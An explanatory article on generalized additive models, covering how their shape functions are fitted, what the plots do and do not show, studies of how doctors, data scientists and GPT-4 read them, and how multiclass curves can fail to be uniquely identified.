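# Interpretability of generalized additive models: what shape functions reveal about what a model has learned

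## What a generalized additive model is and how its shape functions are fitted

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up one contribution per input feature. Each feature has its own curve, called a shape function, which gives its contribution at every value. A GAM for house prices might have one curve for the median income of the district and another for its longitude. The predicted price of a house is a constant plus the heights of all the curves at that house's values.

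GAMs come from statistics. In *Generalized Additive Models*, Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) replaced the straight line that linear and logistic regression give each feature with an unspecified smooth function. Machine-learning researchers returned to GAMs in the 2010s, largely because a small one can be shown as a page of plots that a doctor or loan officer can check before anyone relies on the model. Researchers dispute how much such a check establishes. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) urge restraint in calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical work.

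### The formula

For k features the model is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here y is the outcome, the x's are the features, E[y] is the expected value of y given the features, the f's are the shape functions, and β₀ is the intercept, a constant. The right-hand side is the score. The link function g is a fixed transformation that converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the contributions add. When the outcome is a quantity such as a price, g usually changes nothing, so the score is the prediction.

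For a yes/no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, and the usual link is the logit, log(p/(1−p)), also called the log-odds. Hastie and Tibshirani give two reasons for using it. First, a sum of unrestricted curves can take any value, as can the log-odds, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Second, the logit suits medicine, where a population often has an established level of risk, because that level enters only as an additive constant on the log-odds scale.

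In an invented model of the risk of dying in hospital, the intercept is −2.0, and for one patient age contributes +0.6, blood pressure +0.3 and temperature +0.05. The score is −2.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.05 = −1.05. Inverting the logit gives p = 1/(1 + e^1.05), or about 0.26. This step applies the inverse of the link function, although papers often describe it as passing the score through the link function itself. The intercept alone would have given about 0.12. The number of percentage points that age adds depends on the starting probability, because the same +0.6 raises a probability of 0.12 to 0.20 and a probability of 0.50 to 0.65.

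Nothing so far fixes the height of each curve. Raising the age curve by 1 everywhere and lowering the blood-pressure curve by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. Modellers remove this freedom by centring, which means shifting each curve until its average over the training data is zero and moving the constant into the intercept. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard convention, under which the intercept of an ordinary regression equals the mean outcome. A contribution of +0.6 is then 0.6 more than that feature contributes on average. With a logit link, the intercept is the average score, and converting it to a probability does not give exactly the overall rate of the outcome because the conversion is nonlinear. Centring does not resolve any ambiguity that comes from correlated features.

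A sum of single-feature curves cannot express an interaction, meaning a dependence on two or more features that does not split into separate parts. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, illustrate this with the function log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm splits into 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), so x₁ and x₃ do not interact, even though the formula multiplies them. The product x₂x₃ does not split: raising x₂ by one unit adds x₃ to the result, whatever x₃ happens to be. To capture such cases they added functions of selected pairs of features,

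g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and called the result a GA2M. A pair function needs a heat map instead of a curve, with one feature along each axis and colour for the contribution.

### Three ways of fitting the curves

Data record outcomes and never the separate contributions, so any fitting method has to divide each outcome among the features.

Hastie and Tibshirani did this by backfitting, which estimates one curve at a time and holds the others still. Suppose the other curves were already right. Subtracting them and the intercept from the outcomes would leave the contribution of the one remaining feature plus noise, and a smooth curve through these partial residuals would recover its shape function. At the start the other curves are wrong, of course, so the algorithm goes round and round:

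1. Set the intercept to the mean outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Pick a feature, subtract the intercept and all the other curves from the outcomes, and smooth what remains against that feature. The new smooth replaces the old curve.
3. Do the same for each of the other features in turn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the squared error stops falling.

The 1986 paper used a running-lines smoother, which fits short straight lines in a window that slides along the feature. It named splines as an alternative, and they became the usual choice. A smoothing spline is a chain of polynomial pieces that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on curvature, λ∫f″(x)²dx. A large λ flattens the curve into a straight line, and a small one lets it follow the data closely. *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, 1989) proved that backfitting converges for a class of smoothers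 that includes cubic smoothing splines. Software no longer needs backfitting, because a spline is a weighted sum of known basis functions. Programs can now estimate the weights by maximising a likelihood with the roughness penalty built in, as *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) describes.

Yes/no outcomes need an extra loop because the log-odds of a single patient who died are infinite, so there is no residual to smooth. Hastie and Tibshirani's solution, local scoring, replaces each outcome y with z = score + (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), where the score and p come from the current model. The algorithm backfits an additive model to z, weighting each case by p(1 − p), then recomputes z and repeats until the fit stops improving. They tried it on 306 breast-cancer patients, using age, year of operation and number of affected lymph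 nodes to predict five-year survival. Replacing straight lines with curves reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 328.75 to 308.22 and used about four extra degrees of freedom.

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, built the curves out of decision trees. A tree that uses one feature and has only two to four leaves divides that feature's range into as many intervals and assigns a constant to each. One such tree is far too crude for a shape function, but the sum of hundreds can follow a curve in small steps. All curves start at zero. The algorithm visits the features in a fixed order, and at each visit it computes the residuals of the entire current model, fits a small tree to them using that feature alone, and adds the tree to the feature's curve. This is a form of gradient boosting. Unlike backfitting, which discards a feature's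 old curve at every visit, it keeps the curve and adds a correction. To reduce noise, each step in the most accurate version averages 100 trees fitted to random resamples of the data (bagging). Across eleven real datasets, a variant that also chose the number of leaves by validation had about 5% lower loss on average than the spline GAMs. Random forests, which can use interactions between features, did better still on average.

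This procedure is the basis of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as open-source software in *InterpretML*. The EBM takes very small steps so that the order of the features should not matter, and it can add pair functions afterwards. Caruana (2020) gives the sequence in a tutorial: fit the single-feature curves, freeze them, compute the residuals, rank the pairs, and boost the chosen ones. For each pair, the ranking method, FAST, cuts each feature once and predicts the mean residual in each of the four resulting quadrants. It searches for the cuts that leave the least squared error, then ranks the pairs from lowest error to highest.

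The software has since departed from the textbook algorithm. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* reference page, the defaults since February 2024 mix the fixed rotation through the features with "greedy" steps and begin with heavily regularized smoothing rounds, and these changes may alter the curves. The current default also averages 16 models trained on different portions of the data. The EBMs in two papers may therefore have been fitted by rather different procedures.

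In a neural additive model (NAM), each shape function is a small neural network that takes in one number and outputs one number. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, train all the networks together instead of fitting them in turn to residuals. For each batch of data, the training procedure adds up the networks' outputs, compares this prediction with the true outcome, uses backpropagation to work out how each weight affected the error, and adjusts all the weights at once. This amounts to ordinary gradient descent on one large network in which the features are combined only in the final sum. Plotting each small network's output over the range of its feature gives the curve. The networks in the paper had either three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units or a single hidden layer of 1,024 units designed to fit sharp jumps.

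The accuracy lost by using the additive form varies a good deal. On MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients, Agarwal and colleagues measured an AUC (a score on which 1 is perfect) of 0.830 for the NAM, 0.835 for the EBM and 0.832 for an unrestricted deep network. On California house prices, the typical error was 0.562 for the NAM, 0.557 for the EBM and 0.492 for the deep network. Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared GAMs with neural networks on 430 datasets and found no consistent winner, though neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features. Even when their accuracy is similar, the three families of GAM can produce visibly different curves from the same data.

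### Why the plots describe the model exactly

The argument that a GAM is interpretable starts from its additive form. Each term depends on one feature, so a feature's contribution at a given value is the same whatever the other features are. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) gives this as the reason for treating a shape function's value as that feature's contribution to the output. The premise holds by construction for a plain GAM, but it needs amending once the model has pair functions, because the effect of age, for example, is then split between the age curve and every heat map that involves age.

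A plot can show a function of one feature completely, limited only by the resolution of the page and the range of the axis. A heat map does the same for two features. Functions of three features have no comparable picture, which is a reason to limit each shape function to at most two.

A generalized additive model's prediction depends only on its shape functions and intercept. Nori and colleagues describe each shape function as a lookup table. The model finds the height for each feature, adds the heights and the intercept, and converts the total into a prediction. A person with the full set of plots could reproduce any prediction this way, as accurately as they can read the heights. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that the plots are "not just an explanation but an exact description" of the computation. They contrast this with methods such as LIME, which approximates a complex model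 near one prediction with a simpler one and may misrepresent it.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is only about the model's arithmetic. Agarwal and colleagues also write that a decision-maker can "easily interpret" such models, a claim that only evidence on how people read the plots can support. They concede in a footnote that a GAM is interpretable only if its features are. *BAM* (2026) proposes curves of a simple fixed form, partly on the grounds that free-form shape functions can be hard to interpret on their own. An exact description of one fitted model also doesn't show whether a model with different curves would have fitted the data just as well.

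### Claims about the model, the data and the world

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a GA2M to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They wanted to find patients at low enough risk to stay out of hospital. One of the model's 56 terms lowered the risk score of patients with asthma. People can draw at least three conclusions from the plot of this term, some of which require more assumptions than others.

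One claim is that the model gives patients with asthma a lower score than otherwise identical patients without it. The plot is nearly enough to show this, though the reader also has to know the scale and check any heat map that involves asthma. The claim would be true even if the records were full of errors, because it is about the model.

Another is about the data: among pneumonia patients like these, the ones with asthma died less often than comparable patients without it. Caruana and colleagues judged the pattern real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below that of pneumonia patients in general. For a claim of this kind to rest on a shape function, several things have to be true that the plot itself cannot show:

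- The prediction function, with constraints such as centring, has to fix the curves uniquely (identification).
- A fresh sample of patients has to produce roughly the same curve (structural stability).
- The shape has to come from the data, as opposed to the fitting method's preference for, say, smooth curves over steps (inductive bias).
- Features that carry overlapping information must not have divided a shared effect between them arbitrarily. Hastie and Tibshirani raised this in 1986, noting that the fitted total can be unique while the individual functions are not. They thought it less important where the purpose was prediction.
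- Any interactions that the model omits have to be weak, or the curve will blend effects that differ from one group of patients to another.

Anyone who wants an overview of the data, beyond a single feature, also needs the terms to be few enough to take in.

The causal conclusion, that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, would be false. Caruana and colleagues note that people with asthma are at much higher risk without hospital care. A causal reading requires everything on the list above and assumptions about how the data arose, in this case that patients with and without asthma received the same treatment. Zhang and colleagues complain that papers often present fitted shape functions as "how it is in the real world", and they look to domain experts for any causal meaning.

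Which claim matters depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in lecture slides on pneumonia risk, calls the model a good one for health insurers but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to predict deaths under the care that patients now receive. A doctor's decision changes that care, and a low risk score could keep an asthmatic patient out of the intensive care that made the score low. The repair is easy in a GAM because one can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. But seeing the need for it took more than the plot, because one had to know that hospitals send asthmatic patients to intensive care, which was not among the 46 features.

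## What a single shape function says and how well people read it

People draw conclusions from a GAM by looking at its curves. A curve is readable if someone with only the plot and its labels can correctly answer questions about it: what the feature contributes at a given value, how much the score changes between two values, where the curve rises or falls, and what the vertical axis measures. This definition covers only claims about the model.

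In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation, from inputs to prediction, in a reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each part, including each input, has an intuitive explanation. A GAM with readable curves is close to decomposable, provided that its features make sense. Simulatability is harder to achieve because the person has to combine all the curves, which may be manageable with ten curves but not with 700, however clear each one is.

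*Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) calls interpreting a GAM "straightforward". Experiments with doctors, data scientists and online volunteers partly support this. People are fairly good at reading the shape of the curve, but few can explain the scale on the vertical axis. Many who read a curve correctly also fail to question it.

### What a curve gives exactly

Suppose that one feature moves from a to b while all the others stay where they are. The score then changes by

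fⱼ(b) − fⱼ(a)

which is the difference between two heights on one curve. The intercept and the other curves cancel out, so the answer is the same for every house or patient. In a typical model of house prices, this is also the change in the prediction. In a GA2M, the reader has to add the corresponding difference from each heat map that involves the feature.

Reading a shape function means holding the other features fixed, which is sometimes impossible. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a model on intensive-care data that included both the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and its component scores. Each had its own curve, but a patient's total cannot change while all its components stay the same. The researchers concluded that such curves need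 to be read as a group.

Readers can also misinterpret the zero line, which comes from centring and marks an average. Suppose having diabetes adds 0.5 to a model's score. If 10% of the training patients have diabetes, centring places them at +0.45 and everyone else at −0.05. If half of them have it, the values are +0.25 and −0.25. The difference is 0.5 in both cases, but diabetes looks almost twice as dangerous in the first plot to anyone who measures from zero. Similarly, an age curve that crosses zero at 60 shows that 60-year-olds get the average contribution for age in that dataset. It does not show that 60 is a safe age or that age has no effect there. Some fitting methods centre the curves without a separate step. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023), a penalty on the size of the contributions centres them, because any other offset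 would make the penalty larger.

A fitted curve also has a height where there were no data. Beyond the last observation, a sum of small trees usually stays at a constant height, a smoothing spline usually continues in a straight line, and a neural network's curve depends on the weights it learned. On the plot, these stretches look just like the rest of the curve. Hegselmann and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in ranges with few patients. Their software put about the same number of patients in each bin, so the bins in these ranges were wide, and outliers received risk values that made little intuitive sense. They also removed 157 implausible measurements that would have distorted the plots. A histogram of the feature below the curve shows where the data are, and error bands can also show where the curve is uncertain.

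### From log-odds to probability

A height in log-odds can be negative, and it is not a probability. A step of 0.7 multiplies the odds, p/(1−p), by e^0.7, or about 2, whoever the patient is. The change in probability, as in the earlier hospital example, depends on where the patient starts:

| Score before the step | Probability before | Probability after adding 0.7 | Change in percentage points |
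|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 1.8 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 5.6 |

The step doubles a small risk for the patient in the first row but increases a large risk by about a sixteenth for the patient in the last row. A reader who has only one curve cannot tell which case applies, because the starting score depends on the intercept and all the other features. For rare outcomes, doubling the odds roughly doubles the probability, but the table shows this approximation failing well before the probability reaches one half.

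The base of the logarithm matters too. The questionnaire used by Hegselmann and colleagues gave risks in "log10-odds", a scale on which a step of 0.7 would multiply the odds by 5. But the paper equates the model's base score of −2.48 with a probability of 7.71%, which is right only for natural logarithms. In base 10 it would be about 0.3%. A doctor who took the label literally would have overestimated the effect of every feature, and the study could not have detected this because its questions used the same units as the plots.

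### Doctors as readers

Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether doctors could check a GA2M before a hospital used it. Their model predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay, and its final version had 34 curves and 34 heat maps. A team with medical and machine-learning expertise picked four of each. Half of the eight plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. Some showed the average of a measurement, such as respiratory rate, over the 48 hours, and others involved its standard deviation.

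Twelve doctors from the University Hospital Münster took part: four with a scientific background, four specialists and four residents. They watched a ten-minute video about the model and then filled in a paper questionnaire, with an interactive version of the plots on a screen beside them.

In the simplest tasks, the doctors had to read the risk at a given value or find a value with a given risk. They got 91% right, and most mistakes came from rounding or reading the neighbouring bin. The researchers considered this a very weak indicator of interpretability, and they had made the tasks easier by leaving out bins too narrow to see.

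The main test had 30 statements about important properties of the plots, such as that a respiratory rate of 35 breaths per minute goes with a lower risk of death than a rate of 30. Each doctor answered yes or no to every statement, and 83% of the 360 answers were right. Specialists scored 89% and residents 78%. Random guessing would get half of the answers right on average, so 83% is the expected score for people who know about two thirds of the answers and guess the rest.

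Some of the statements were loosely worded. Several were about whether a certain value of a feature leads to a "higher than average probability" of death. The expected answer is presumably yes wherever the curve lies above zero. But a positive height shows only that this feature contributes more than it does on average, and the patient's other features may still bring the probability below average. A doctor who understood exactly what the zero line means might therefore have hesitated over a question that a less careful reader would have found easy.

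It is hard to say which kinds of plot were difficult to read. Accuracy on the statements differed little between curves and heat maps, or between plots that agreed with medical knowledge and plots that contradicted it. The similar accuracy for curves and heat maps is somewhat surprising, because *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* treats the difficulty of visualising pair functions as a drawback of including them. However, with only four heat maps and four curves, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants did worst at reading values off the curves of standard deviations.

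Most of the evidence on difficult shapes comes from the doctors' written comments. The two most common complaints, with seven mentions each, were that risks fluctuated with small changes in a feature and that heat maps showed only a weak signal. Five comments mentioned bins too small to distinguish, and another five mentioned odd behaviour at very high or very low values. The software's default of 256 bins probably contributed to both the fluctuations and the tiny bins. Doctors liked straight-line relationships and being able to read exact values with the mouse. These comments show what doctors disliked reading, which may differ from what they misread.

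The doctors were also confident that they understood the plots. Their median rating was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, although the median for residents was only "slightly uncertain". About one answer in six was wrong, so the researchers warn that doctors may overestimate their understanding.

For each plot, the doctors also decided whether to include the function in the model. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the researchers had expected it to be low. Some doctors accepted many functions and intended to treat the predictions with caution, while others accepted only functions that matched what they knew. This is a more serious problem than the 17% of wrong answers for a hospital that relies on doctors to remove bad functions, because two doctors can read a function the same way and still disagree about whether to keep it.

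### Data scientists as readers

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build models for a living. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and a set of plots, and watched them work. Six used a GAM fitted with InterpretML. The other five used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction of a complex model among the features, with plots of a similar kind. The task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The researchers built six common problems into the data and the questions:

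| Problem | Form it took in the study | People who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values replaced by the mean | An age of 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education in two versions, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in four broad groups | 3 |
| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
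| Too few cases for debugging | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 |

On average, a participant noticed 2.5 of the six problems. This average somewhat overstates how well the plots revealed problems, because the questions nearly pointed out the two that most people noticed. The other four were defects in the data. The 11 participants could have noticed these defects 44 times in total but did so 11 times, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. The published counts do not separate GAM users from SHAP users.

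The replaced ages are the most useful case because they affect a shape function directly. Giving so many high earners the same age made the predictions spike at 38. One GAM user saw that 38 had the highest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The participant read the curve correctly, but then decided that it made sense without asking why people aged 38 should earn so much more than people aged 37 or 39. Someone who reads curves well can therefore still accept an artefact as a pattern in the data, or go on to treat it as a cause.

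Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience of machine learning. They randomly assigned each person to GAM or SHAP plots, and showed about half of each group a manipulated version. In preregistered comparisons, people with GAM plots answered more of the four multiple-choice questions correctly, felt surer that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort. These results favour the GAM plots as a whole, but only one of the four question blocks dealt with the age curve. The others dealt with the ranking of features and with explanations of single predictions. The two groups also saw plots of different models, though these were about equally accurate.

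The survey also asked people to describe what the axes represented. For the curves, only 1.9% described the score axis accurately, and 7.5% were partly accurate. Another 43% repeated the label, and 47.6% did not understand it. People often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the actual outcome. These figures pool GAM and SHAP users, so the shares for GAMs alone could differ somewhat. Either way, many people could pick the right answer from a list but could not explain the numbers on the axis.

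In the manipulated version, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the feature ranking and in the explanations of single predictions, so that the least important features seemed to matter most. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and few voiced suspicion. Their ratings of whether the model was ready for deployment did not differ detectably from those of people who saw the proper charts. Across the whole survey, only about a third of participants gave a neutral or low rating. The paper does not mention scrambling the curves themselves, so this part of the survey tests how critically people treat a set of plots and is weaker evidence of how they read a single curve.

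In exploratory analyses, people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately, and the more accurate readers were less willing to deploy the model. But experience may not always help. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a small study of SHAP plots, 11 novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and 12 experts answered 74.2% correctly.

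In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024, *Interpretability Gone Bad*) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data, again with the age of 38 inserted for a tenth of the high earners. Twenty-four had the standard GAM plots. A control group of 25 had a boosted-tree model without ready-made explanations and had to write or find code for any plot they wanted. The GAM group got 44% of the answers right and took 3.9 minutes on average. The control group got 59% right and took 19.7 minutes.

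The GAM group's score is worse than it looks because random guessing would have produced 40%, since two of the five possible answers to each question counted as correct. An interactive dashboard built on the same type of GAM did not help. Its 22 users scored 41% and reported more mental effort than the people with static plots.

The 2024 paper's explanation is that people settle for a "good enough" answer when they can get one from a plot. Many wrong answers were of a type that the researchers had designed to look obvious from the charts. The control group also read more documentation and wrote more code, which suggests that ready-made plots replaced work that would have led to better answers. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the plots from that of the extra time. It also does not measure how well people read curves on their own, since only one of the five questions was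 about how income varied along a single feature. Another asked why the model had misclassified someone, which requires more than reading a curve.

### Mental effort and correct reading

The doctors' complaints about fluctuating curves raise the possibility of measuring how hard a curve is to read before showing it to anyone. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) generated 1,120 plots by fitting three types of GAM to 20 datasets, then selected 144 that covered a wide range of shapes. They removed the feature names and standardised the axes so that only the shape could affect how hard a plot was to read. After some practice at reading values, 57 people rated the plots for mental effort on a scale from 1 to 9. Each plot was rated by at least 12 people.

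The best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, by which the researchers mean local maxima and minima. The raw count explained 73.2% of the variance between plots. Its logarithm explained 86.4%, because an extra kink adds less effort when the curve already has many. The fitted formula is

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The paper applies the formula to curves that three types of GAM produced for the same feature. The curves had 6, 4 and 50 kinks, and the formula gives efforts of 4.40, 3.94 and 7.14. The choice of fitting method can therefore make the curve for the same feature easier or harder to read.

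The 86.4% is for ratings averaged over a dozen or more people, which removes most of the variation between individuals. When people chose the more demanding of two plots, the formula matched their choice 75.4% of the time, contradicted it 15.6% of the time and gave a tie otherwise. Counting kinks also worked only slightly better than counting "visual chunks", the sections of a curve between reversals of its trend, which explained 85.7%.

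A reader may find a smooth curve easy to read and still mistake its height for a probability, or work hard at a jagged curve and get every value right. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that effort is only one aspect of interpretability, but they report a preliminary analysis in which more people misread values on plots with higher predicted effort. This is some evidence of a link between effort and understanding, but only for the simplest kind of reading. The number of kinks also doesn't show whether they are noise, so fitting a smoother model to lower the predicted effort could remove a real threshold along with the random wiggles.

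In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) directly tested how simpler curves affect readers. Their method starts with a spline GAM, smooths its curves, turns some into straight lines and drops others. It shows each straight line as a single number, its slope, on a compact chart. It aims to reduce the number of visual chunks while losing little accuracy.

In the main experiment, 398 online workers each saw one of three models of Boston house prices: the full GAM, a simplified version, or a linear model shown only as slopes. They studied the display until they felt they had memorised it, then redrew some of the relationships from memory. Afterwards they saw the display again and answered questions about how much the price would change if one factor moved from one value to another. The correct answer is fⱼ(b) − fⱼ(a), which a curve gives exactly.

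People read the simplified and linear displays faster than the full GAM and redrew them more accurately. But on questions about changes in price, their errors were smallest with the full GAM, larger with the simplified version and largest with the linear model. This is probably because readers can subtract one height from another on a curve, but have to multiply when they are given a slope. One participant with the simplified version complained of "doing a large portion of the math". Simplifying the curves may therefore be a mistake when readers will have the plots at hand, even though it makes the curves quicker to study and easier to remember.

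The three groups did not differ in the mental effort they reported, which seems to conflict with the findings of Kruschel and colleagues. The study designs may explain the difference, because each of Abdul's participants saw a single display, found it demanding and had nothing to compare it with, while Kruschel's participants judged dozens of plots against each other. Abdul and colleagues also used an objective measure, reading time, in a preliminary study of 305 people. The numbers of graphs, chunks and slopes, together with each person's age and accuracy of recall, explained only 34% of the variance in the logarithm of individual reading times.

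Both experiments excluded people who had trouble reading graphs. Kruschel and colleagues kept 57 of 83 recruits after a test that required a perfect score. About one in five of the 1,858 people who attempted Abdul and colleagues' main survey passed the screening, and the researchers concluded that most lay users are not qualified to interpret such explanations effectively. House prices also don't need to be converted from log-odds. The good performance with full curves therefore comes from capable readers working on an easy scale. A patient or loan applicant shown the same type of plot on a log-odds scale would probably do worse.

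### Language models as readers

Researchers can also give a shape function to a language model as text. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, fitted GAMs with InterpretML and converted each curve to a list of values. They gave GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 one list at a time, along with a description of the dataset, and asked it to describe the general pattern before asking specific questions. They could handle each curve separately because GAMs are additive. The text of their whole pneumonia model was 43,592 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) long, too many for GPT-4 at the time, but no single curve needed more than 2,345. To summarise a whole model, they gave the language model the descriptions of all its curves.

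The tests of basic reading used 31 curves from several datasets:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

When GPT-4 misread a value, the curve often needed many decimal places. It also wrongly classified 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, although most of the 9 nearly were. Its success rates can't be compared with the doctors' because the doctors had to find their answers on a picture.

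A language model might describe a curve using what it learned in training instead of the curve itself. To test this, Bordt and colleagues altered some curves so that they contradicted well-known facts. In a model of survival on the *Titanic*, they swapped the contributions for men and women. GPT-4 then reported that being male raised the log-odds of survival, called the result counterintuitive and suggested further investigation. It added that the contributions were not raw survival probabilities, a distinction that many data scientists in the 2020 survey had missed. When the researchers flipped all the curves of a flower-classification model upside down, GPT-4's description changed accordingly.

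GPT-4 was less careful with the original *Titanic* model. It went from the positive contribution for women to saying that women had a higher survival rate, and then to the policy of "women and children first". All three claims are true here, but the curve alone supports only the first, which is about the model. The second is about the data, and the third is about what happened on the ship.

In the most ambitious test, the researchers asked GPT-4 what was surprising about the pneumonia model's curve for creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. GPT-4 pointed out that the predicted risk fell once creatinine passed about 5.0 and again after about 10.4, although high levels usually indicate worse health. It noted the wide confidence intervals and suggested that there might be too few patients at those levels, or that such patients received more aggressive treatment. A clinician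 rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful. The treatment hypothesis has the same form as the explanation of the asthma effect already published for this dataset, so GPT-4 may have borrowed the idea. For a fuller analysis of surprises in health data, the paper refers to 2023 work by Lengerich and colleagues.

Bordt and colleagues call their evidence on whether the answers follow the curves "far from conclusive", and they recommend treating the answers as hypotheses for experts to verify. The evidence includes only a handful of altered curves, and only one clinician judged the creatinine answer. Both language models date from 2023, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the error counts are mainly of historical interest. Even a language model that read the curve perfectly couldn't settle the creatinine question, because the list of values contains no information about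 how the hospitals treated those patients.

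## When the same predictions allow different shape functions

Even a correctly read curve may be only one of many that would have given the same predictions. A model's shape functions are identified if its prediction function, together with any stated constraints such as centring, allows only one set of them. If they are not identified, more data cannot help, because even unlimited data could at best reveal the expected outcome for every combination of feature values that occurs, and more than one set of curves gives those same expected outcomes. Even a claim about the model, such as "its risk score rises with age", may then depend on which set the software happened to produce.

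### Constants

The simplest failure is the one from the hospital example, where a constant moves from one curve to another. If the features can take every combination of values, a plain GAM has no other freedom. Suppose that f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) are equal everywhere. Then

f₁(x₁) − g₁(x₁) = g₂(x₂) − f₂(x₂)

The left side does not depend on x₂ and the right side does not depend on x₁, so both must equal a constant. Centring fixes that constant. (Features that carry overlapping information can allow more than constants to move, which is a separate problem.)

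Other conventions work equally well. The help page *Define tensor product smooths or tensor product interactions in GAM formulae* for mgcv, a widely used R package, describes an option that makes a curve pass through zero at a point the user chooses. An age curve could be zero at 40, for example, instead of averaging zero over the patients. Differences between heights on the curve stay the same, so they were identified even before centring. In their 2025 review, Zhang and colleagues note that leaving a model free to shift its curves in this way can produce different interpretations from different random starting points.

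### Models with several classes

A yes/no outcome needs only one curve per feature, because the probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes". With three or more possible outcomes, a GAM usually has a separate curve for every feature and class. Each class k gets a score Fₖ, the sum of its own curves, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(Fₖ) / (exp(F₁) + … + exp(F_K))

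Adding any function g of age to every class's age curve multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(g(age)). This factor cancels, so all the probabilities stay the same. Centring cannot remove this freedom because g can have any shape.

An invented model with three classes and one feature illustrates the consequences. All the curves are straight lines that start at zero, and the feature goes from 0 to 1:

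| Class | Change in curve, version 1 | Change in curve, version 2 | Change in curve, version 3 | Probability at 0 | Probability at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +1.67 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −1.33 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

In version 1, the curve for B rises while the probability of B falls by two thirds, because the score for A rises faster. Version 2 subtracts 2 from every change and version 3 subtracts 1.33, but all three versions make identical predictions.

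Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, drew six such versions of a three-class model. In one all the curves rose, in another they all fell, and in a third they oscillated. To choose among equivalent versions, they proposed two conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** at each value of a feature, the curve for a class should rise if the log-probability of that class rises on average among the data points with that value, and fall if it falls.
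- **Smoothness:** the curves should vary as little as possible in total, as measured by their squared slopes and squared jumps.

One shift per feature value is enough to satisfy the first condition for all classes at once. Under softmax, classes whose curves rise more gain more in relative probability. Adding the same slope to every curve keeps this order but can change which curves rise and which fall. The repair method, Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability, subtracts the average slope across classes at each feature value. If this gives any curve the wrong direction, the method adjusts the shift by just enough to correct it. In the invented model, the average change is 4/3, and subtracting it gives version 3, where all three directions match the probabilities.

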